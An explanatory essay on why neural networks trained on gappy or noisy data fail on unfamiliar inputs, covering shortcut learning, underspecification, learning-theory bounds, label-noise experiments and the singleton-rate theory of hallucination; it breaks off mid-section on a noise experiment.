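# Why neural models trained on incomplete and noisy data are unreliable and brittle on unfamiliar inputs

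## What the claim says, and the ideas needed to test it

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. They recognise faces and transcribe speech, and today's chatbots and software agents run on very large ones. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story about that year's International AI Safety Report, general-purpose models can excel in complex settings and still fail at counting objects. A common explanation for this uneven performance is that a model learns from a finite collection of text, images and labels with gaps and errors in it, which makes the model unreliable and brittle on inputs that the collection did not prepare it for.

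The claim is plausible, but other features of these systems could cause the same failures. To tell the explanations apart, we need a rough idea of how the models work and a few definitions.

### How a neural model learns

A network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. A training program sets the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of a network that sorts photographs of faces into male and female. The weights start at random values. The program feeds the network a face, compares the output with the label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer to the label. After many rounds, the network may correctly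 label the faces it was trained on and, if the training went well, new faces too. Researchers call success on new examples generalisation. Because the program adjusts the weights only to bring outputs closer to the labels, it cannot ensure that the network relies on the face rather than, say, the lighting.

A language model learns from text in the same way. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. The encyclopedia describes an early version from 1991, in which Jeffrey Elman's network learned to predict the next word in sentences with a vocabulary of 23 words. Current models train on a large share of the public web. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability p, and training reduces the penalty −log p for the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 (in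 natural logarithms) if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The total penalty over a corpus is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, errors included. This stage is called pre-training. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and rewards to shape how it behaves.

To answer a question, a trained model computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Suppose a question has three possible one-token answers, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two runs give the same answer with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, so they differ 46% of the time even though the model hasn't changed. The software can instead pick the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.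 In principle, every run then gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

### The training distribution

The training distribution is the mix of inputs, with their relative frequencies, from which a model's training data came. Frequency matters because a model trained on a million pages about Paris and two about a nearby village will probably learn only Paris well. An input is out of distribution if it is absent from the mix or very rare in it. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. A hospital that buys a new scanner causes a distribution shift even though the model hasn't changed. It is hard to tell which inputs are out of distribution for a language model, because nobody can read the whole corpus, and a question that looks new may appear in it almost word for word.

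### Imperfect data and unreliable behaviour

Training data can have coverage gaps and noise, or errors. A coverage gap is a fact, case or combination that the data lack or show too rarely for a model to learn it. If no web page gives the opening hours of a village bakery, a model can't learn them by training on the web. Random noise follows no pattern and tends to cancel out over many examples, as when volunteers labeling bird photographs occasionally hit the wrong key. Systematic noise consistently errs in the same direction for some kind of input. If the same volunteers all mistake young gulls for another species, the model can learn the mistake as if it were true.

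A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data by accident and fails elsewhere. It can occur in data with no errors. For example, cows in photographs usually stand on grass, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes networks that recognise cows in a meadow but miss them on a beach. A rule that relies on such a pattern instead of the intended feature is called a shortcut.

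People blame these imperfections for three kinds of failure. The first is error on unfamiliar inputs, as when a chatbot is asked about a tax rule that changed last month and answers from the old rule. The second is disagreement between runs. A tenant might paste in a lease, ask whether it allows subletting, and get a yes, then ask the identical question an hour later and get a no. Run-to-run consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to an identical prompt. The third is prompt sensitivity, where the answer changes with the wording, format or order of a prompt even though its meaning stays the same. For example, "Can I take these two pills together?" might produce a warning when "Is it fine to combine these two pills?" does not. Prompt sensitivity is a form of brittleness, which is a large change in behaviour after a small change in the input that should not matter.

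*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that such problems are symptoms of a single reliability deficit, though researchers usually treat them as isolated. It also warns that more capable systems are not automatically more reliable. The unified view makes sense for measuring a system, but it is risky for finding a cause, because the failures may not share one. The tax error comes from stale data, while the tenant's two answers require some randomness in the system. The two answers about pills could differ even with no randomness and no relevant fact missing from the data.

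### The claim as a chain

Spelled out, the claim has four steps:

1. The training data are imperfect.
2. The model absorbs the imperfections, because training rewards it for reproducing the data.
3. Ordinary tests do not reveal this, because the test questions come from the same source and share the imperfections.
4. The failures appear when the inputs move away from that source.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers removed the link between position and shape, it dropped to random guessing because it had learned to rely on position and had learned nothing useful about shape.

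At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. This is an example of underspecification, where many rules fit the training data equally well but disagree on new inputs. Testing on more pictures with the same layout could not have distinguished these three rules. Yet machine learning researchers usually test this way, splitting one dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other.

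The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

So the chain can hold, but not necessarily for every failure. Random errors in the data may average out before the model learns them. Prompt sensitivity also fits the last step poorly, because both questions about the pills are ordinary English and neither is obviously unlike the training data. Anyone who blames the data for that failure has to explain what changed between training and use.

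### Brittleness before training data

The complaint that AI systems are brittle is older than this explanation for it. In the 1980s the dominant form of AI was the expert system, a program that drew conclusions from facts and if-then rules supplied by specialists. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, called these programs brittle, meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limits. His example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections and performed as well as experts when used as intended. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. When given the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease,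 which medicine came to understand only after MYCIN was finished, the program output "unrecognized response".

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) attributes the brittleness to subconscious knowledge that the experts relied on but that never made it into the rules. Writing down even their conscious knowledge was slow and expensive, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) identifies this knowledge-acquisition bottleneck as the limit on the whole programme.

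According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advocates of neural networks promised that these systems, which learn from examples, would avoid the brittleness of symbolic rules and degrade gracefully. Given noisy input or a few broken units, a network would become somewhat less accurate, whereas a conventional program would typically fail outright. John Holland had a similar hope for rule systems that learn from reward, which he designed to cope with "perpetual novelty" (Forrest and Mitchell, 2016).

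Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, tested the case for networks on a small problem. An imaginary lemonade plant had eight instruments, each of which gave a false reading between 5% and 25% of the time, and the task was to diagnose one of eight faults or none. Gallant argued that a hand-written rule such as "if a hydrogen gauge shows a problem, conclude that there is a hydrogen problem" would be brittle because it ignores the evidence from the other gauges. He trained one network on clean examples and another on examples with random false readings mixed in. On noisy test cases, the network trained with noise scored about 810 out of 1,000, compared with about 750 for the network trained on clean examples. On clean cases, the network trained with noise got 90% right, while the other got 100%.

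Gallant's result shows that noise in training data can help when the model will be used on similarly noisy data. He corrupted only the instrument readings and left the diagnoses correct, so his experiment is no evidence that wrong labels are harmless.

The promise of graceful degradation covered noisy signals and broken parts, not unfamiliar situations. Mitchell notes that deep networks, the many-layered kind that became dominant in the field after 2010, make unpredictable errors in situations unlike their training data. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend and colleagues, 2025) opens with the point that brittleness, once a main criticism of expert systems, is now a problem for large language models too.

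MYCIN was never trained on data, so flawed training data cannot be the only cause of brittleness. A defender of the data explanation can reply that a rule book is also a finite stock of knowledge, and that MYCIN had trouble with cholera because of a gap in its rules, equivalent to a gap in training data. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) instead attributes the brittleness of both generations of systems to a lack of common sense to fall back on once their expertise ran out. Whether more data could supply common sense is disputed. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that the sources of brittleness were "still not completely understood" and left open whether more layers and more data would be enough.

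### The rival explanations

Four other causes could produce some or all of the same failures.

The training objective is a strong candidate for a cause of unreliability and brittleness. Pre-training rewards a language model for probable text, which is not always true or relevant, and it would still favour common phrases if the corpus were flawless. In image classification, Geirhos and colleagues point out that the usual objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor, and that the standard method of adjusting weights also favours simple rules. A modified objective can force the network to use all the information available.

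Architecture, the way the units connect, also matters. In the star-and-moon network, every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same small detector across the whole picture, could not have taken the position shortcut, even if trained on the same pictures. Language models have a comparable weakness, because they read tokens in a sequence and their usual design does not guarantee that shuffling a list whose order is irrelevant will leave the answer unchanged.

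Some of the disagreement between runs comes from the way operators run the model, most obviously from drawing tokens at random. Computers also round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which a machine adds long lists of numbers can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, even under greedy decoding. This randomness cannot fully explain prompt sensitivity, since Hergert and colleagues used greedy decoding and still found answers that changed with the wording.

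Finally, the fault may lie in the measurement. An answer key can be wrong, a grading program can reject a correct answer because of its format, and two prompts that a researcher considers equivalent may differ in meaning. Contamination, the presence of test questions or near copies of them in the training data, inflates the score on the old test, so an accurate score on a new one looks like a sharp drop in performance.

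These explanations are compatible. Geirhos and colleagues list architecture, training data, objective and optimisation as jointly determining what a network learns. In the star-and-moon case, either pictures with varied positions or a convolutional network would have blocked the position shortcut. The data and the architecture therefore both caused the failure in the everyday sense, and it makes little sense to ask what percentage each contributed. It does make sense to ask whether better data would have prevented a given failure if everything else had stayed the same, because that question has a definite answer.

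### What each kind of evidence can establish

Mathematical theory can prove that a certain imperfection must lead to a certain rate of error in every model that meets the proof's assumptions, but the proof does not establish whether a commercial language model meets them.

Experiments that damage data on purpose come closest to answering the question about better data. Researchers train two models on data that differ only in the damage, and repeat the comparison to average out chance, so they can attribute the difference in behaviour to the damage. This can show that a given type and amount of damage is enough to cause the failure, but not that natural data contain the same amount or that a model trained on undamaged data would avoid the failure. Because training is expensive, many of these experiments use models far smaller than the ones people rely on, and researchers then have to argue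 that the results also apply to the larger models.

In tracing, researchers work backwards from a real failure to the real training data, for example by counting how often a fact occurs in the corpus and comparing the count with the error rate. This lets them test the claim on models in actual use, provided the training data are open to inspection. The evidence is only correlational, however, because facts that appear rarely also tend to be obscure or complicated, and either property might cause the failures instead.

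Tests of finished models show that a failure exists and how large it is. They can also rule out some rival explanations, as greedy decoding rules out random sampling. But each tested model has one fixed training history, so the scores alone cannot show how a different history would have changed the results. This limitation is worse in reports from deployed systems. They show the real consequences of input changes that no laboratory arranged, but the users, the surrounding software and the model version may all have changed at once, and the failures that become public are not a representative sample.

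Repairing a model can help test whether its training data caused a failure, but the results are easy to misread. If developers add only the missing examples and the failure disappears, the data explanation gains considerable support. Another kind of repair proves less, because it can work without revealing the cause. A failed repair is also ambiguous. Shortcuts rarely disappear just because a dataset grows, as Geirhos and colleagues observe, and the new examples may repeat the old patterns. A defender of the data explanation can always reply that the right examples were still missing, so the explanation is testable only if it names those examples before anyone adds them.

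## What learning theory predicts

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how well a rule learned from a finite set of examples works on new ones. Most of its guarantees assume that the new examples come from the training distribution, which isn't true of unfamiliar inputs. Some results don't need this assumption, and a few recent ones deal directly with language models. We can use these results to distinguish the failures that gaps or noise in the data make inevitable from those they only make possible.

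### A ceiling on error after a distribution shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how badly a classifier can do when the inputs change. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the mail of one group of users and then goes to a new user, whose mail is different. For any rule that the training program could have produced, they proved that

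error on new mail ≤ error on old mail + D + λ

(A further term covers the uncertainty from estimating D on finite samples and shrinks as the samples grow.)

An ordinary test measures the error on old mail. D is half the distance that the paper defines between the two kinds of mail. Any two rules that the program could have learned disagree on some fraction of the old mail and some fraction of the new, and D is the largest difference between those fractions for any pair of rules. Two collections can therefore look very different and still have a small D, as long as the differences have little effect on how often the available rules disagree. Estimating D doesn't require labels for the new mail, because it only involves measuring how well a classifier can tell the two collections apart. Finally, λ is the lowest total error, on old mail plus new, that any single available rule can achieve.

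The proof has three steps. On new mail, the learned rule can be wrong only where the best joint rule is wrong or the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on new mail than on old mail. On old mail, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding D to the error rates in these steps gives the bound.

With an old error of 2%, a D of 0.30 and a λ of 3%, the error on new mail is at most 35%, but it could also be 2%, or zero. The network that sorted stars from moons by their position shows why this upper limit doesn't predict the actual error. The position rule and the shape rule agree on every training picture but disagree on half the pictures once position is random, so D is at least 0.5. The old error was close to zero, and so is λ if the network could represent the shape rule. The upper limit is therefore at least 50%, and the network did end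 up guessing at random. A network that had learned shape would have the same upper limit but make almost no errors.

For a flexible network, the ceiling can be useless. Suppose the network can distinguish old inputs from new ones perfectly, as the pneumonia classifier perhaps could have done from the metal tokens on the scans. The rules "always answer no" and "answer yes only if the input is new" then agree on every old input and disagree on every new one, so D is 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 100%.

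One kind of failure does follow with certainty from λ. Since no rule has a combined error below λ, a rule with a small error on the old data must have an error of at least λ minus that amount on the new data. If a tax authority changes the right answer to 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions, no rule can give both the old and the new answer to the same question, so λ is at least 10%. A model that learned the old answers perfectly will then get at least 10% of the questions wrong. Ben-David and colleagues make the general point that when λ is large, training on the old data alone can't be expected to produce a good rule for the new data. Stale data are therefore a clear case where the data explanation must be right.

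### Many rules with the same score

The bound does not account for how a training program chooses among rules that fit the training data equally well, even though those rules can give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a model might predict a number y from two features, x₁ and x₂, by computing w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If both features always equal y in the training data, any two weights that add up to one fit perfectly, including (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2). On an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, these three models predict 1, 0.5 and 3.

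The random starting weights determine which model results from training. Because the features are equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. A model that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), while one that starts at (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7). If the program answers "yes" above 0.5, the two models give opposite answers to the new input. One example in which the features differ would determine both weights, whereas even a million more with equal features would not. The problem is therefore strictly a coverage gap, and it occurs even without noise.

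D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same effect in full-size networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance choices in training. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, which shared their pre-training on a separate collection and differed only in the final training stage. They then stress-tested both groups on artificially damaged ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

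| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

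The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on the ordinary test, and a copy's ordinary score gave little indication of its score on the pixelated ones. Two copies picked at random disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

The table also shows that differences between seeds explain little of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy on pixelated images fell by 56 percentage points on average, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points, so nearly all of the drop was common to all 50 copies. This could still be underspecification if the copies all settled on similar shortcuts when a better rule would have fitted the training data just as well. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative, since changing the seed explores only some of the rules that fit.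 But an experiment in which every copy fails cannot show that a better rule was available.

The evidence from other fields varies in strength. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Copies of a classifier of skin conditions varied most clearly on one of the skin types tested, but the evidence there was weaker (p = 0.03). The researchers also trained the language model BERT five times and adapted each version to new tasks with 20 different random seeds. When the task was to rate the similarity of sentences, the models' scores on the ordinary test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. The correlation between their associations of gender with occupation and American employment figures ranged from 0.3 to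 0.7, so the ordinary test could not be used to tell how heavily a given copy relied on gender stereotypes.

D'Amour and colleagues separate these cases from failures in which the shortcut improves the ordinary score. For example, one network learned to use the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions. The marks may reflect information that the rest of the photograph does not contain, so a network that ignored them would score worse on the ordinary test. A developer can't find the desired rule by choosing among the top-scoring ones, because it isn't among them. The developer would need new data without the marks or a different objective.

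Underspecification also explains less about everyday inconsistency than it may seem to, because the experiment compares separately trained models. When one chatbot gives a tenant two different answers about the same lease, both come from the same set of weights, trained with a single seed.

### What random noise does to a probability

So far every training label has been correct. Suppose now that "yes" is the right answer to a certain kind of question with probability p, and that each label flips to the opposite answer with probability r, where r is below one half. A label reads "yes" if the answer was "yes" and the label survived, or if the answer was "no" and the label flipped. The probability of a "yes" label is therefore

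p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = (1 − 2r)p + r

Suppose one of two labels is correct for an input with probability p, and noise flips each training label with probability r. That label then appears in the data with probability p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, which is 0.74 for p = 0.9 and r = 0.2. The noise moves the probability towards one half but not past it, because it multiplies the distance from one half by 1 − 2r, which is positive when r is below one half. A classifier that learns these frequencies and outputs the more likely label will therefore give the same answers as it would without the noise, and only its confidence will be wrong.

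Label noise does more harm when a language model samples from its distribution. The model answers "no" 26% of the time instead of 10%, and the chance that two runs agree falls from 82% to 62%. If the right answer is always "yes" and a fifth of the labels are wrong, a model that matches its training data perfectly gives the wrong answer in a fifth of its runs. With greedy decoding it would always answer "yes", but it would still assign that answer a probability of only 80%. The effect of label noise therefore depends on how the operator runs the model.

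Even the reassuring half of this result assumes enough examples for the errors to cancel out. Suppose a yes-or-no fact has a definite right answer, each copy of it in the training data has a 20% chance of being flipped, and the model learns whichever answer appears in most copies. If the fact appears once, the model has a 20% chance of learning it wrongly. With five copies the chance is about 6%, and with 25 it is below 0.1%. Random noise therefore does considerable harm to what a model learns about the nearby village but little to what it learns about Paris. Noise and coverage gaps make each other worse, which an average error rate for the whole corpus does not show.

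The argument fails for systematic noise, because the flip rate can exceed one half for some kinds of input. Volunteers who label birds may make few mistakes overall and still mislabel 60% of young gulls. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.6, the formula gives 0.42, so the wrong answer becomes the more likely label, and more labels from the same volunteers only make the model more confident in that answer.

All this assumes that the model matches the frequencies in its data. Real networks may instead memorise individual errors, or correct them using patterns from elsewhere in the corpus. Only experiments that deliberately add noise can measure how far real networks depart from the formula.

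### Errors from flawless data

Language models can hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, even when their training data contains no noise. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) begin *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with an example. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in the autumn, when his birthday falls. They set out to prove that pre-training produces such errors even if every statement in the corpus is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

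The argument first relates writing true statements to recognising them. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Then set up a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and the other half are errors drawn evenly from all the possible ones. Any language model can take this test. We count it as accepting a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. For every language model,

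share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × (share of mistakes on the test) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly the model is calibrated.

The factor of two comes from comparing how often the model generates false statements with how often it makes mistakes on the test. It can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with a probability above the threshold of 1/E. The statement appears on the test with probability 1/(2E), so the model generates it at least twice as often as the test includes it. If the model rejects a true statement, it has given that statement too little probability. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold about the same total probability as the training distribution does, so the probability missing from the true statements must have gone to false ones.

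The calibration term δ is the difference between how often training examples pass the threshold and how often the model's own output does. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because if scaling all the model's high probabilities up or down together could reduce its penalty, training would already have made that adjustment. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, but less so after post-training. The theorem is about the pre-training stage. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because it is so badly calibrated that the lower bound drops to zero or below.

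### The singleton-rate theorem

To use this relation, we need to know how many mistakes a model must make on the test. Kalai and colleagues work this out for arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from one another. In their setup, each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. Birthdays roughly fit this description.

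For facts of this kind, the singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. It is a good estimate of how often the next question will concern a fact the model has never seen, because removing a randomly chosen training example leaves the data without its fact exactly when that fact was a singleton. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

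The theorem allows a model to get every singleton right. One of the models constructed in the proof memorises every answer it has seen even once, and it errs only on questions whose answers never appeared. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains why such errors are unavoidable. Training cannot depend on an answer that is missing from the data, so we can treat the right answer as if it were drawn after training has finished. On the true-or-false test, the model therefore does no better than a coin toss on these questions, on average. Doubling a mistake rate of one half gives one, so the whole share of unseen questions counts as errors, apart from some small corrections.

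For N training examples, and with W as the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, the result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so 2/W is 0.0055. With a singleton rate of 20% and one million training examples, the third term is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or 0.118, and the error rate is at least 7.7% before subtracting the calibration term. With 100 million examples, the third term falls to 0.015 and the guaranteed minimum rises to 18%. With fewer than about 325,000 examples, the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error. The guaranteed minimum rises with N because the singleton rate becomes a better estimate of what is missing. If the extra data also repeated more of the facts, both the singleton rate and the error would fall.

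Kalai and colleagues also prove that their bound is nearly the best possible. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, some calibrated model errs at most about 20.1% of the time, so the theory determines that model's error rate to within about two percentage points.

These are percentages of examples, not people. If celebrity birthdays make up 80% of the examples and the other 20% are one-off mentions in obituaries, the singleton rate is 20%, even if most people in the data appear only once. The error rate is weighted the same way, on the assumption that users ask about celebrities as often as the corpus mentions them. Users who mostly asked about obscure people would find more errors. Kalai and colleagues admit that this assumption is unrealistic and expect higher error rates where it fails.

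The proof assumes that the corpus contains no false statements, so the errors it guarantees come from gaps in the data, not from noise. Removing errors from a corpus would not supply the birthdays missing from it. Kalai and colleagues expect noisy data to cause more errors, and they cite evidence that models repeat falsehoods from their training data, but they do not analyze this effect formally. The theorem also partly explains why runs disagree. When a birthday is missing, nothing in the training data favors any date, and if a calibrated model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates, two runs will agree only about 0.3% of the time.

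### How far the theorem reaches

In the controlled simulations of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate, as the theorem predicts. They then made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, and in some cases this halved the hallucination rate. So, at least in a simulation, developers can reduce falsehoods without supplying any missing facts if they accept worse calibration.

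Counting facts in a corpus also takes much less work than checking a model's answers. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that simple statistics of the training data can be used to estimate a model's hallucination rate if the model is sufficiently well calibrated. Many finished chatbots don't meet this condition, because post-training tends to disturb calibration.

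*Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which the singleton-rate theorem extends. The 2024 lower bound becomes vacuous once the corpus passes a certain size, unless one assumes some regularity in the facts' probabilities. Without that assumption, collecting more text might be enough to avoid hallucinations. The singleton-rate theorem avoids this problem because its correction for sample size shrinks as N grows, but to get this result it assumes that answers are random and independent. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but much less so for a person's native language, which a model can often guess from a name or a birthplace.

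*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) is more optimistic. It accepts a separate argument from computability theory that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, but proves that the probability of hallucination can be made negligible with a suitable algorithm and enough data of sufficient quality. This is consistent with the singleton-rate theorem, because a corpus that repeats every relevant fact has a singleton rate of zero. The paper concludes that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the dataset or the algorithm. It leaves open whether anyone could collect such a dataset, and for private birthdays surely no one could.

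Some errors have little to do with missing facts. When the singleton rate is near zero, as it is for the capitals of countries, the bound is uninformative. Models rarely get capitals wrong, but they are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though websites, CVs and other publications repeat the real ones. Kalai and colleagues raise this case and suggest that the network may store such facts poorly compared with a database filled from the same training data.

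Kalai and colleagues also give an example in which the form of the model certainly causes the errors. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model can use only the words "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has learned from. Current models have a milder version of this problem with spelling because they read tokens, not letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, went through the letters one by one and found the single D. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data, which would make a gap in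 the data an unlikely cause.

### Why models keep guessing

Pre-training explains why a newly trained model gives false birthdays, but not why finished chatbots still do, since developers can also train a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame how the field scores its tests. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A blind guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero, so abstaining is never the best strategy, however unsure the model is. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave only partial credit.

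Published scores on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the incentive to guess. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of the questions and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. If a correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four leading models of late 2025. They compared each model's plain answers with its results under a safeguard in which it answers twice and abstains if it judges the two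 answers inconsistent.

| Model | Accuracy: plain | Accuracy: with safeguard | Score with a stated one-point penalty: plain | Score with a stated one-point penalty: with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when the question stated a penalty for errors. The researchers also report an improvement when the question states that errors carry no penalty, but for that test they changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. That result therefore does not show that abstaining can raise a model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring. At penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without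 the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting this safeguard, but not that they caused the models to guess. Showing that would require developing two models from the same starting point under different scoring rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations affect models indirectly, because developers choose data, training methods and final models with the scores in mind.

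If the argument is right, a model gives a false birthday only when its training data lack the date and its training rewards guessing. Either supplying the date or teaching the model to abstain would prevent the error. Web search fills some of the gaps, but the model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing.

Stating the penalty also makes a test less like ordinary use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely specify how confident they want an answer to be. The tenant who asks about subletting will not add that a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good, so the model has to infer the stakes from the question.

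## Experiments that add noise to the training data

If a network only learned the frequencies in its training data, random label noise would lower its confidence but leave its most likely answer unchanged. When there are many possible labels, the right one can remain the most common despite a great deal of noise. If 30% of the labels in ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, were wrong and the errors were spread evenly over the other 999 categories, each wrong label would appear on about 0.03% of the pictures in a category, compared with 70% for the right one. To test whether real networks behave this way, researchers corrupt a known share of the training data and train again.

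*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) cites two results from 2017. Zhang and colleagues showed that networks memorise random labels, and Rolnick and colleagues showed that networks tolerate massive label noise. These findings are compatible because random errors have no pattern that carries over from one example to another. A network can memorise the wrong label on one photograph without changing its answer for the next. But if every label is random, the network can learn nothing that helps with new photographs.

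### Wrong labels on photographs

A network that tolerates noise on an ordinary test may still do worse on unfamiliar inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared performance on both kinds of input in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023). They trained copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet after switching between 0% and 30% of the labels to other categories at random. They also trained copies on 15 million captioned photographs, adding noise by swapping captions between pictures. The table gives each network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The caption-trained networks classified these pictures without any training on ImageNet labels, which is why their scores are much lower.

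| Share corrupted | Trained on labels | Trained on captions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 32.6% |
| 5% | 79.2% | 30.9% |
| 10% | 78.6% | 29.5% |
| 20% | 76.3% | 27.7% |
| 30% | 73.1% | 26.5% |

Real networks therefore lose accuracy where the ideal frequency-learner would lose none, but they lose fewer percentage points than the percentage of labels corrupted.

The main experiment reused these networks for other tasks, as most people do with pre-trained networks. Chen and colleagues froze each network and trained only a new final layer on top of it. In 14 familiar tasks, such as recognising flowers, cars or pet breeds, they trained and tested the final layer on pictures from the same source. In the shifted tasks, the test pictures came from a different source; for example, the final layer might learn 345 kinds of object from photographs and then have to recognise them in sketches and clip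 art.

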